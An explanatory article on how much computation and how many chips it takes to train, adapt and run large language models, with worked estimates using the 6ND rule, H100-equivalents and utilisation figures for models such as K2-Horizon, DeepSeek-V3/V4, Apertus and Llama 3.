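# How many chips it takes to train a frontier language model, and who can build one

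## What training, adapting and running a language model involve

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a piece of text continues. ChatGPT and its rivals run on such models, as do coding assistants and most of the AI agents that now do office work. A model's abilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers by running a huge amount of arithmetic over a huge amount of text, on chips built for that arithmetic. The chips are expensive and in short supply, so who can build a model depends largely on who has them.

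An organisation with chips can train a model from nothing, adapt a model that someone else trained, or run an existing one. These jobs need very different amounts of computation. The number of chips a university, start-up or government has limits which of them it can do, and with how large a model. Once a few terms are defined, these limits can be roughly estimated with multiplication and division.

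### From raw text to an answer

Most developers publish little about how they build their models. The Institute of Foundation Models at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence is an exception. In November 2026 it released six models, the largest with about 379 billion parameters, together with their training data, code and logs. The institute's paper, *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), describes the whole process from raw text to finished product.

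The first step is to split text into tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, drawn from a fixed vocabulary, which for this model has 250,624 entries. Developers count training data in tokens, but the count for a given text varies slightly with the vocabulary. The smallest K2-Horizon model has a vocabulary of only about 64,000, so it splits the same text into more tokens.

Pre-training, the long first stage, comes next. The parameters begin at essentially random values. The model receives a passage and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software compares those probabilities with the actual next token, calculates how a small change to each parameter would have improved the prediction, and makes the change. For the largest K2-Horizon model, one such step covered 4,096 passages of 8,192 tokens each, or about 34 million tokens. The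 team ran 450,000 steps, for a total of 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and other material, much of it machine-generated. The model gains most of its knowledge and general language ability during pre-training, which also took most of the computing, according to the K2 Team.

The largest K2-Horizon model is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Most of its layers contain 192 small sub-networks, called experts, and a routing component picks eight of them for each token, alongside one that always runs. About 24 billion of the model's 379 billion parameters are therefore active for any one token. The active parameters largely determine how much arithmetic each token requires, but the chips still have to hold all the parameters in memory because the next token may use different experts.

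After pre-training, the team trained the model on a further 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data and lengthened its context, the amount of text it can take in at once, from about 8,000 tokens to about 512,000. Developers loosely call this mid-training. The field has no standard definition, so *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) offers a working one: an intermediate phase, shorter than pre-training and longer than the fine-tuning that follows.

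Post-training turns the pre-trained model into something people can use. The K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train separate copies of the model in five domains, including search, tool use and scientific reasoning. In each domain, the model attempted tasks, a program scored the outcome, and the training software adjusted the parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. The team then merged the copies into one model, which took a few minutes, and finished with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on demonstrations of good answers. That last round used 330 billion tokens, about 2% of the pre-training total. Post-training took 13.3 days in total.

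Outsiders can also fine-tune a model if its weights are open. K2-Horizon's are, so anyone can download its parameters and train them further on, say, a hospital's records or a company's code. They pay only for training on the new tokens, since the model has already been trained on 15 trillion. A small laboratory can therefore have a capable specialised model even if it could not have trained the original.

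Inference is the running of the finished model. A user types a question, and software splits it into tokens. The model processes them and produces probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The parameters do not change during inference. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training, but a service with many millions of users produces so many answers that inference can occupy very large numbers of dedicated chips.

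### Accelerators, speed and precision

These chips are accelerators, often called GPUs because many of them descend from graphics processors. They specialise in doing very many simple calculations in parallel, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the computing used for AI. Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022, is the usual point of reference. Google designs its own accelerator, the TPU, and Amazon has a series called Trainium.

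FLOP and FLOP/s are often confused. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers, and training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second and measures the speed of a chip or cluster. The database behind Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* follows the usual rule of counting a combined multiply-and-add as two FLOP.

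A chip's peak speed is the rate its maker quotes for ideal conditions. Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) for 16-bit arithmetic, but this figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips some of the numbers because they are zero. According to a footnote in Nvidia's datasheet, the peak without sparsity is half that, or about 989 trillion FLOP/s for ordinary (dense) arithmetic. People who miss the footnote overstate a cluster's speed by a factor of two.

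Suppose a small training job needs 10^20 FLOP. One H100 at its dense 16-bit peak would take

10^20 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 per second) ≈ 101,000 seconds,

or about 28 hours. Eight H100s would take three and a half hours. The total is 10^20 FLOP either way, and only the speed has changed. Real jobs run well below peak, so both times are optimistic.

"16-bit" refers to precision, the number of binary digits the chip uses to store each number. Using fewer bits makes the numbers less exact but saves memory and usually increases speed. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's throughput, and the common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. A byte is eight bits, so each parameter of the largest K2-Horizon model takes up two bytes at 16-bit precision and one byte at 8-bit.

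| Precision | Bytes per parameter | Size of the weights | H100 dense peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2 | 758 GB | 989 trillion per second |
| 8-bit | 1 | about 379 GB | 1,979 trillion per second |
| 4-bit | 0.5 | about 190 GB | no faster 4-bit mode |

The 758 GB is the size of the released file. The smaller sizes are calculated from the parameter count, and real 4-bit files are somewhat larger because they also store scaling factors. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so holding the 16-bit weights takes ten of them and holding the 4-bit weights takes three, not counting the working memory a conversation needs.

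Training needs higher precision than inference because it adds up millions of tiny corrections to the parameters, which could otherwise be lost to rounding. The K2 Team did most of the arithmetic in 16 bits but kept a master copy of the parameters in 32. Training also uses memory for data that inference does not need, including the pending correction for each parameter and running averages of past corrections. A machine that runs a model comfortably may therefore have too little memory to train it, however fast the machine is.

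### Comparing unlike chips

Few large buyers own only H100s. To compare mixed fleets, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. The method in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* takes each chip's peak dense speed at 8-bit precision, divides it by the H100's, and multiplies by the number of chips:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's peak 8-bit speed ÷ H100's peak 8-bit speed).

Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Older chips count for less than one each. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) lists 147,645 A100s, the generation before the H100, as 46,554 H100-equivalents, or a little under a third of an H100 each. Adding up chips of different generations without converting them can easily give a total that is wrong by a factor of three.

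The measure uses only a chip's rated speed, so Epoch AI describes it as an imperfect proxy. Sometimes even that figure is unavailable. Huawei, for example, has published no 8-bit speed for its Ascend 910C, so You and colleagues assumed that it was about double the 16-bit speed.

During inference, a chip can run far below its peak arithmetic speed. The 32-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model, at 70 GB, just fits on one H100. To produce a single token, the chip has to read essentially all the weights from its memory, which takes around 20 milliseconds at the H100's 3.35 terabytes per second. The arithmetic, one multiply-and-add per parameter, would take less than a tenth of a millisecond at peak speed. With only one user, the chip therefore spends nearly all its time waiting for memory, and a chip with twice the FLOP/s and the same memory would be hardly any faster. Operators reduce this problem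 by serving many users together, so that the chip reads the weights once for all of them, but memory still matters a lot.

That is why Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, added memory and communication between chips to the comparison. In a later analysis for Epoch AI, Li found that the world's capacity for agentic inference, the running of models as agents, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents are a more defensible measure for training, where arithmetic is a larger part of the work. Even for training, though, ten thousand chips on a fast shared network count the same as ten thousand scattered over fifty buildings, although only the networked chips can readily work on one model.

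The number of chips can mislead even before any conversion. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) separates the computing power a developer uses from what it owns, because the two often differ. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their chips. Google owns a very large number, but its laboratory Google DeepMind cannot use a large share of them, because Google rents some to other firms and needs others for its own products. The relevant N is the number of chips a buyer can use on one job for as long as the job lasts.

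### Three meanings of "GPT-class"

Politicians, investors and journalists often ask how many chips it takes to build a "GPT-class" model. The question can mean at least three things, and the answers differ by orders of magnitude.

Training a frontier language model can mean doing roughly as much computation as OpenAI did to train GPT-4, released in 2023, whatever model results. That total is a fixed number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which newer chips complete faster.

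More often the speaker wants a model that performs as well as GPT-4 did. Developers today would not repeat the 2022 recipe, because they have better data and training methods and can learn from stronger models that already exist. The computing needed for a given level of performance therefore keeps falling. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* predicts that smaller and cheaper models will quickly match today's frontier too.

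The phrase can also mean matching the best GPT available now, which requires more compute over time. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, the requirement grows 25-fold in two years. In December 2026, Our World in Data named OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that September, as the model with the highest estimated training compute. About half of the notable models in the same database have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones, so another model may have used more.

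The same buyer could thus have plenty of chips to match GPT-4's performance, too few to repeat its training run in a reasonable time, and no chance of matching GPT-6 Astra. A headline about a "national GPT" could be based on any of these facts.

Whether a model counts as GPT-class depends on the test and on what the buyer needs the model to do. The largest K2-Horizon model scored higher than GPT-5.6 Terra, one of OpenAI's 2026 models, on Toolathlon-Verified, a benchmark of how well models use software tools. But the K2 Team name expert-level scientific reasoning as its main gap.

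## Counting the operations a model needs

Two numbers largely determine how much arithmetic pre-training takes: how many parameters the model has and how many tokens it processes. Researchers combine them in a simple rule,

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. A developer who runs the same text through the model twice counts its tokens twice.

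### Where the six comes from

Most of a language model's parameters are in matrices, which are large grids of numbers. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long. At every layer the chip multiplies that list by the layer's matrices, so each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. A token that passes through N parameters therefore requires 2N operations. This computation, called the forward pass, ends with the model's prediction of the next token. Inference consists only of forward passes.

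Training adds a backward pass. Once the software has compared the prediction with the actual token, it starts at the last layer and works back to the first, with two calculations at each. It works out how the error would change if the layer's parameters changed, which it needs in order to adjust them. It also works out how the error would change if the layer's inputs changed, which it needs in order to continue to the layer before. Each calculation is a matrix multiplication as large as the one in the forward pass, so each costs another 2N. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of satellite data, sets out this split, and *CWM* (2025), a report on an open-weight model for computer code, arrives at the same total:

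2N (forward) + 2N (parameters) + 2N (inputs) = 6N operations per token.

The software then applies the adjustments only once per step. A step in a large run covers millions of tokens, so this adds a negligible number of operations per token.

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens. The rule gives

6 × (175 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

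### How far off the rule is

The largest omission is attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the ones before it. Comparing tokens involves no parameters, so 6N leaves it out, and each token needs more comparisons in a longer passage. *CWM* estimates that attention adds 6 × S × d × L operations per token in training, where S is the length of the passage, d is the model's width (how many numbers represent a token) and L is the number of layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, and it trained on passages of 2,048 tokens, so attention adds about 1.4% to its total. With passages of 131,072 tokens it would add 88%, and with a million tokens it would take about seven times as many operations as everything else.

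*Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) repeats a 2020 rule of thumb that attention is a fairly small part of the computation as long as the model's width exceeds a twelfth of the passage length. But at that threshold, attention in a standard design takes as many operations as the rest of the model, so the width has to be many times larger before anyone can safely ignore attention. GPT-3's width was 72 times the threshold.

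Developers mostly avoid the problem by training on short passages and using longer ones only late in training. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek began training its 2026 models on passages of about 4,000 tokens and moved in stages to a million. DeepSeek also changed the attention mechanism so that each token is compared with a compressed selection of earlier ones. At a million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 27% as many operations per token as its predecessor, V3.2, even though it uses more parameters for each token. This reduction is possible only because attention made up most of V3.2's operations at that length.

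Recomputation also adds operations. The backward pass uses intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them when needed. Recalculating everything means a second forward pass, which raises the operations per token from 6N to 8N, or by a third. DeepSeek's engineers select individual results to recalculate, which adds less computation. Analysts usually leave this repeated work out of C and treat it as lost efficiency, since a machine with more memory would not have to do it. Adding it to C and also lowering the assumed efficiency to account for it would count it twice.

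A smaller ambiguity is which parameters to count in N. The table that turns tokens into numbers needs a lookup and hardly any arithmetic, but the matrix that turns the model's output into probabilities does need arithmetic. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) treats the contribution of such matrices as minimal in large models. That works for a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, but less well for a mixture of experts. In the largest K2-Horizon model, the two matrices hold under 1% of all parameters, but they are equivalent to 13% of the 23.6 billion active parameters in the rest of the model. For ordinary pre-training, it is reasonable to expect an error of around 10%, which is much smaller than the uncertainty in N or D when estimating a secret training run.

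### Counting a mixture of experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, N in the formula has to be the number of active parameters. A token that skips an expert causes no arithmetic there in either direction. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

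Using all 671 billion parameters would give about 6 × 10^25 operations, which is 18 times too high. The mistake is easy to make because headlines usually quote the total parameter count. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the mistake would make DeepSeek-V3 seem to have taken three times as much computation as GPT-4, when it took about a sixth as much. The low operation count is a major reason the final run's cost was famously low.

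DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of the 2026 models, has 1.6 trillion parameters. Each of its layers contains 384 experts that tokens may or may not reach, plus one that always runs. The model uses six of the 384 for any one token, which brings the active parameters to 49 billion. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, for a total of

6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is three times DeepSeek-V3's total but only about half of GPT-4's. The table also includes the smaller V4-Flash, the largest K2-Horizon model and the model that Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, describes in *Kimi K2* (2025).

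| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Pre-training tokens | 6ND | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.15 × 10^23 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 400 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 480 |
| K2-Horizon (largest) | 379 billion | 23.6 billion | 15.1 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 | 640 |
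| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 670 |

A developer can add experts without adding operations. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from a government-funded South Korean project to build national AI models. It has 519 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes its successor, for which the developers raised the number of experts per layer from 192 to 256. The total rose to 688 billion parameters, while the active count stayed at 33 billion.

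Active parameter counts are growing too. Moonshot's later *Kimi K3* has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. Training a model of that size takes about 6.2 × 10^23 operations per trillion tokens, roughly twice as many as GPT-3's entire pre-training.

Operation counts don't measure how good a model is. V4-Flash took fewer operations to train than DeepSeek-V3, but even before post-training it beat V3.2, a descendant of V3, on most of DeepSeek's own tests.

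### Choosing the size of the model and the amount of text

Developers often use the formula in reverse. The A.X K2 team knew it would have 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips for about 70 days, so it estimated how many operations that would allow and designed the model to fit. At 33 billion active parameters, every 10^24 operations are enough to train on about 5 trillion tokens, and halving the parameters would raise that to 10 trillion.

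*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., DeepMind, 2022) gives the best-known answer to how to split a compute budget between parameters and training tokens. The team trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Developers at the time were building much larger models on much less text. To test the result, the team trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which had used about as much compute.

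Substituting D = 20N into the rule gives C = 120N², so the best size, N, is the square root of C ÷ 120. For GPT-3's budget, that is about 51 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens. OpenAI made GPT-3 more than three times that size and trained it on less than a third as many tokens.

Researchers still use the ratio as a baseline in experiments. *Know What You Need* (2026), a paper on recomputation, trains a 488-million-parameter model on 9.76 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Commercial developers use far more tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues asked how to get the best model from a fixed training budget, which leaves out the computation needed to run the model afterwards. Each token at inference takes 2N operations, so once a model has processed three times as many tokens for users as it did in training, running it has taken as much arithmetic as training it. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro,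 that happens after about 100 trillion tokens. A developer who expects heavy use therefore prefers to train a smaller model for longer.

The smallest model in *K2-Horizon* is an extreme case, with about 5,700 tokens of pre-training per parameter. The K2 Team built it for devices with little memory and trained its 0.88 billion parameters (not counting the input and output matrices) on 5.03 trillion tokens. At the Chinchilla ratio, the same 2.7 × 10^22 operations could have trained a model of about 15 billion parameters. That model would probably have predicted text better, but it would have needed 17 times as much arithmetic for each token of an answer and would have been useless on the intended devices.

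It is less clear how far developers exceed the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues recommended when they train mixtures of experts, because that ratio came from dense models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on about 670 tokens for each of its 49 billion active parameters, but only about 21 for each of its 1.6 trillion total parameters, which is almost exactly the recommended ratio. Neither figure is quite the right comparison. Experts that are idle for one token are trained on others, so the model can learn more than a dense model with 49 billion parameters, but less than a dense one with 1.6 trillion.

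Whether a developer runs short of text depends on how many tokens it wants to use per parameter. The largest training runs in 2025 and 2026 use roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. With that much compute, a dense model at 20 tokens per parameter would have about 2 trillion parameters and need about 41 trillion tokens, not much more than DeepSeek already has. At DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratio of tokens to active parameters, the same run would need nearly 240 trillion tokens. FineWeb, a large public collection of web text, contains about 15 trillion.

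At any fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the number of tokens rises with the square root of compute, so fivefold annual growth in compute requires a little over twice as much text each year. Leading laboratories do not say how much text they have, and some of it is not public. But a developer that wants to keep its model small while training with the most compute probably cannot find enough new text. It can repeat the text it has, accept a larger model, or generate text by machine, as the K2 Team did for much of its data. Generating text also takes compute, about two operations per active parameter of the model used for each token, and 6ND for the new model does not include it.

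### Why reinforcement learning needs a separate count

In pre-training the text already exists. In reinforcement learning the model has to produce its own, by attempting a task many times, before there is anything to learn from. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divides the work into generating attempts, scoring them and updating the model. Generation costs 2N operations per token. The update is ordinary training and costs 6N for each token it uses. If the model generates G tokens and the software trains on K of them,

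C ≈ 2NG + 6NK + the cost of scoring.

If the software uses every token once, the total is 8N operations per token, not counting scoring. K can be much smaller than G. DeepSeek's method compares several attempts at the same task, and if all of them succeed or all of them fail, the model learns nothing from the comparison, even though generating the attempts took computation.

Scoring can take almost no accelerator time, for example when a short program checks the answer to a mathematics problem, but it can also involve further models. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts operations for a reward model, which reads the whole attempt and gives it one score, and for a critic, which gives a value at every token. Each adds two operations per parameter per token to read the attempt, and a critic that learns alongside the main model adds the usual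 four for its own backward pass. DeepSeek's final stage is similar in that the new model writes text, specialised versions of it compute the probabilities they would have given each token, and training moves the new model's probabilities towards theirs. With one specialist of the same size, this takes 10N operations per token.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) compares training stages by dividing the operations in each by 6N, which converts them into an equivalent number of pre-training tokens. A token that takes 8N operations then counts as one and a third. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reinforcement learning on a trillion self-generated tokens would take about 3.9 × 10^23 operations, or 4% of pre-training, so it would match pre-training at about 25 trillion tokens. It would still occupy the chips for longer, because during generation they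 spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5–20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning and 15–35% in pre-training.

The share of training compute that goes to reinforcement learning has changed quickly, and hard numbers are scarce. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as a small fraction of training cost in the early days of o1 and o3, OpenAI's first reasoning models. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel (2026), analysts at SemiAnalysis, reported that the laboratories were "laser focused" on increasing it. K2-Horizon's compute still went mostly to pre-training. But Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, said that post-training its model Composer 1.5 took more compute than pre-training the base model (quoted in Digital Applied, 2026).

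Some experimental evidence supports a rising share for reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports trials that fixed a total budget and searched for the best point to switch from pre-training to reinforcement learning. For a model of 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. A badly pre-trained model gains too little from reinforcement learning, but further pre-training eventually brings diminishing returns. The model is thousands of times smaller than a commercial one, so the direction of the trend is more informative than the percentages.

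Lambert (2026) argued in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that complete post-training at the frontier is becoming as hard to afford as pre-training was in early 2023. Small post-training budgets may therefore not stay competitive.

The extra operations do not affect pre-training loss, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, because that loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives an example from the same disclosure: three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal index of capabilities. The test settings varied, so small differences may mean little, but OpenAI's o3 also scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5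 despite a worse loss.

For recent frontier models, 6ND therefore gives a minimum for total training compute. If other developers split compute between the stages as Cursor did, their true totals would be more than double the pre-training figure. Published totals, however, may already include post-training. Anthropic said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic later clarified that this includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on LessWrong. If so, pre-training alone took even less.

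## Turning operations into chips and days

In a given number of days, one chip can do a certain number of operations: its peak speed, times the share of that speed it reaches in practice, times the seconds it runs. Dividing the training compute by that number gives the number of chips:

chips = training compute ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds).

Suppose a developer wants to repeat GPT-4's training run on H100s in 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, and expects the chips to average 40% of their peak. Before rounding, the usual estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the developer needs

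2.1 × 10^25 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7,776,000) ≈ 6,800 H100s.

On the same assumptions, a frontier-scale run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes about 163,000 H100s. Nvidia's newer GB200 has a dense 16-bit peak of 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so the same run takes about 64,000 GB200s.

Regulators use the formula in reverse, to work out how much compute a training run used. In guidelines for companies that must determine whether parts of the EU's AI Act apply to them, the European Commission (2025) multiplies the number of chips by the training time in seconds, the peak speed of each chip and utilisation. If the number of chips changes during a run, the developer calculates the compute for each period and adds the results. The Commission accepts an error of 30% either way.

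### Where the inputs come from

The maker's datasheet gives the peak speed, but one product name can cover several chips. NVIDIA's website lists two versions of the H100. The SXM version has a dense 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, and the NVL version has about 835 trillion. A datasheet from NVIDIA (2024) implies 800 trillion for a third version, the PCIe card. A cluster of PCIe cards therefore needs about 24% more chips than the 6,800 above, even if everything else is equal.

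For the GB200, Nvidia's figure covers a whole rack of 72 chips and assumes sparsity. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), a paper on training with 4-bit numbers, calculates a single chip's speed by dividing 360 × 10^15 FLOP/s by 72 and then by two.

Utilisation is much harder to determine. The standard measure is model FLOP utilisation (MFU), the rate at which the chips perform the operations the model needs, divided by their peak rate. It counts only those operations, roughly 6N per token. A team can measure its own MFU soon after starting a run by counting tokens per second, but anyone planning a run or estimating someone else's has to assume a value. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, puts the usual range for language models at 20–60%.

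Published figures cover most of that range. Meta reached 38–43% on up to 16,384 H100s, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering dangerous material out of training data, reports 56% on 128 H100s. But a small cluster does not guarantee high utilisation. *Mecellem Models* (2026), a paper on models for Turkish law, reports only 19–21% for further training of two small models on up to 400 H100s.

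New chips often start with low utilisation because software has not yet been optimised for them. Nvidia reported that when its engineers first trained DeepSeek-V3 on GB200s, they got 606 trillion FLOP/s from each chip, or 24% of the 16-bit peak. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a paper on Nvidia's training software, reports 1,048 trillion, or 42%, for the same model on the same type of chip. Better software probably explains most of the difference, although the two set-ups may not have been identical. The later test forced the model to spread its tokens evenly over the experts. That isn't guaranteed in a real run, so utilisation may well be lower.

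Even when an H100 does nothing but multiply matrices, it reaches only about 794.5 trillion FLOP/s, according to an engineering handbook that *Deep Ignorance* cites. That is 80% of the datasheet figure, and a training run falls below it because the chip also has to do other work.

Some developers quote hardware utilisation, which counts recomputation, instead of MFU. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on a simulator for AI systems, reports 57.8% hardware utilisation and 46.2% MFU for a run on 6,144 of Google's TPU v4 chips. A planner who uses the higher figure with 6ND will order a fifth too few chips.

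MFU figures also tend to come from periods when a run is going well, but the formula needs an average over the whole run, including the hours when chips fail, restart or wait. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run on Nvidia's B300 chips in which MFU was 21% once training had settled down, but slow restarts lowered the average to 18%. An average of 40% over 90 days would be a very good result. A team building its first large model would do better to plan for 20–30%.

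According to the Joint Research Centre, the most advanced models usually train for two to four months, so 90 days is a typical length for a training run.

### How far the answer can move

Each row of the table changes one or two of the original assumptions and keeps the rest.

| Assumptions | GPT-4-scale, H100s | 5 × 10^26 FLOP, H100s | 5 × 10^26 FLOP, GB200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days, 40% utilisation, 16-bit | 6,800 | 163,000 | 64,000 |
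| 20% utilisation | 13,700 | 325,000 | 129,000 |
| 30% utilisation | 9,100 | 217,000 | 86,000 |
| 50% utilisation | 5,500 | 130,000 | 51,000 |
| 30 days | 20,500 | 488,000 | 193,000 |
| 60 days | 10,200 | 244,000 | 96,000 |
| 180 days | 3,400 | 81,000 | 32,000 |
| 8-bit, twice as fast | 3,400 | 81,000 | 32,000 |
| 8-bit, 26% faster | 5,400 | 129,000 | 51,000 |
| 30 days and 20% utilisation | 41,000 | 975,000 | 386,000 |
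| 180 days and 50% utilisation | 2,700 | 65,000 | 26,000 |

The last two rows differ by a factor of 15, although the model, the text and the chips are the same. A claim that a model "takes 10,000 GPUs" therefore means very little unless it also gives the number of days. Even in the most favourable row, a GPT-4-scale run needs thousands of H100s and a frontier run needs tens of thousands.

8-bit arithmetic has two rows because the theoretical doubling in speed is much larger than the gain some teams have measured. The 26% comes from *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), a report on two open models that Swiss universities trained on a national supercomputer. About 8 trillion tokens into training the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model, the team switched many of the matrix multiplications to 8-bit, which raised each chip's speed from 6,960 tokens a second to 8,790. After another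 300 billion tokens, the model's predictions had become noticeably worse, and the team switched back.

The same researchers later trained stably in 8-bit with a modified architecture, and DeepSeek trained V3 largely in 8-bit. But the chips still have to move data and do some calculations at higher precision, and this work speeds up less or not at all. In the *Megatron Core* tests, H100s training DeepSeek-V3 in 8-bit reached 368 trillion FLOP/s each, only 19% of their 8-bit peak. That is slightly slower than the 380–430 trillion Meta got from the same chip in 16-bit with a simpler, dense model. A calculation that uses the 8-bit peak should therefore also use a lower utilisation.

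Reinforcement learning needs its own calculation because its utilisation is lower. If a fifth of a run's operations are reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation and the rest are pre-training at 40%, finishing in the same 90 days takes 60% more chips than the simple formula gives. For a frontier-scale run, that is about 260,000 H100s instead of 163,000.

### Checking the formula against two disclosed runs

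Few developers publish enough to test the formula. The Apertus team did. Its larger model has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, so 6ND gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Hernández-Cano and colleagues counted the operations in more detail, including attention, and got 6.74 × 10^24, or 7% more. The main run took about 6 million GPU-hours on Nvidia GH200s, which combine a processor with a GPU as fast as an H100. The utilisation was therefore

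6.74 × 10^24 ÷ (6,000,000 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 32%.

The team also measured training speed directly. In a run on 4,096 chips, each chip processed 723 tokens a second. At about 4.5 × 10^11 operations per token, that is 33% of the chip's peak speed, so the figures are consistent.

At 4,096 chips, 6 million GPU-hours is only 61 days, but the team points out that this total leaves out failures, downtime, loading the model and early performance problems. The actual run took several months on between 2,048 and 4,096 chips. Now that the system works, the team thinks it could realistically train the model in about 90 days on 4,096 chips, which would be 8.8 million GPU-hours and an overall utilisation of 21%.

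Someone who had planned this run with the usual 90 days and 40% utilisation would have ordered about 2,200 chips, little more than half of what the team now considers realistic. The formula works here, but the planner would have left no allowance for lost time and assumed a utilisation that Meta reached with a great deal of experience.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, is an older example and a much larger run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly twice the estimate for GPT-4. In the main configuration, 16,384 H100s each reached about 400 trillion FLOP/s, so the run should have taken

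3.8 × 10^25 ÷ (16,384 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 5.8 million seconds,

or 67 days. Meta says that more than 90% of the elapsed time went into useful training. Allowing for 10% of lost time gives about 75 days and an overall utilisation of roughly 36%.

The calculation leaves out a few things that would lengthen the run. Meta used only 8,192 chips for part of it, and the final stage, with passages of up to 131,072 tokens, ran at 38% instead of 41%. The Joint Research Centre reports a more detailed operation count of 4.06 × 10^25, which would add about five days. In a reply to *Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run*, a LessWrong commenter gives Llama 3 as an example of a run of up to 90 days. The formula seems to be right to within a couple of weeks, but this is a weaker test than Apertus because we have no exact total to compare it with.

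Both examples start from a known operation count. Estimating the count from chip-hours is riskier, because any error in the assumed utilisation causes a proportional error in the result. In one of its examples, the European Commission takes a model that used 370,000 hours on H100s, assumes 50% utilisation and gets about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At the 32% utilisation Apertus achieved, the result would be 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and the first estimate would be too high by more than the Commission's 30% margin.

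### Why a buyer cannot simply wait longer

A buyer with too few chips could in principle train for longer. At 40% utilisation, a GPT-4-scale run takes 614 days on 1,000 H100s, and a frontier-scale run takes four years on 10,000.

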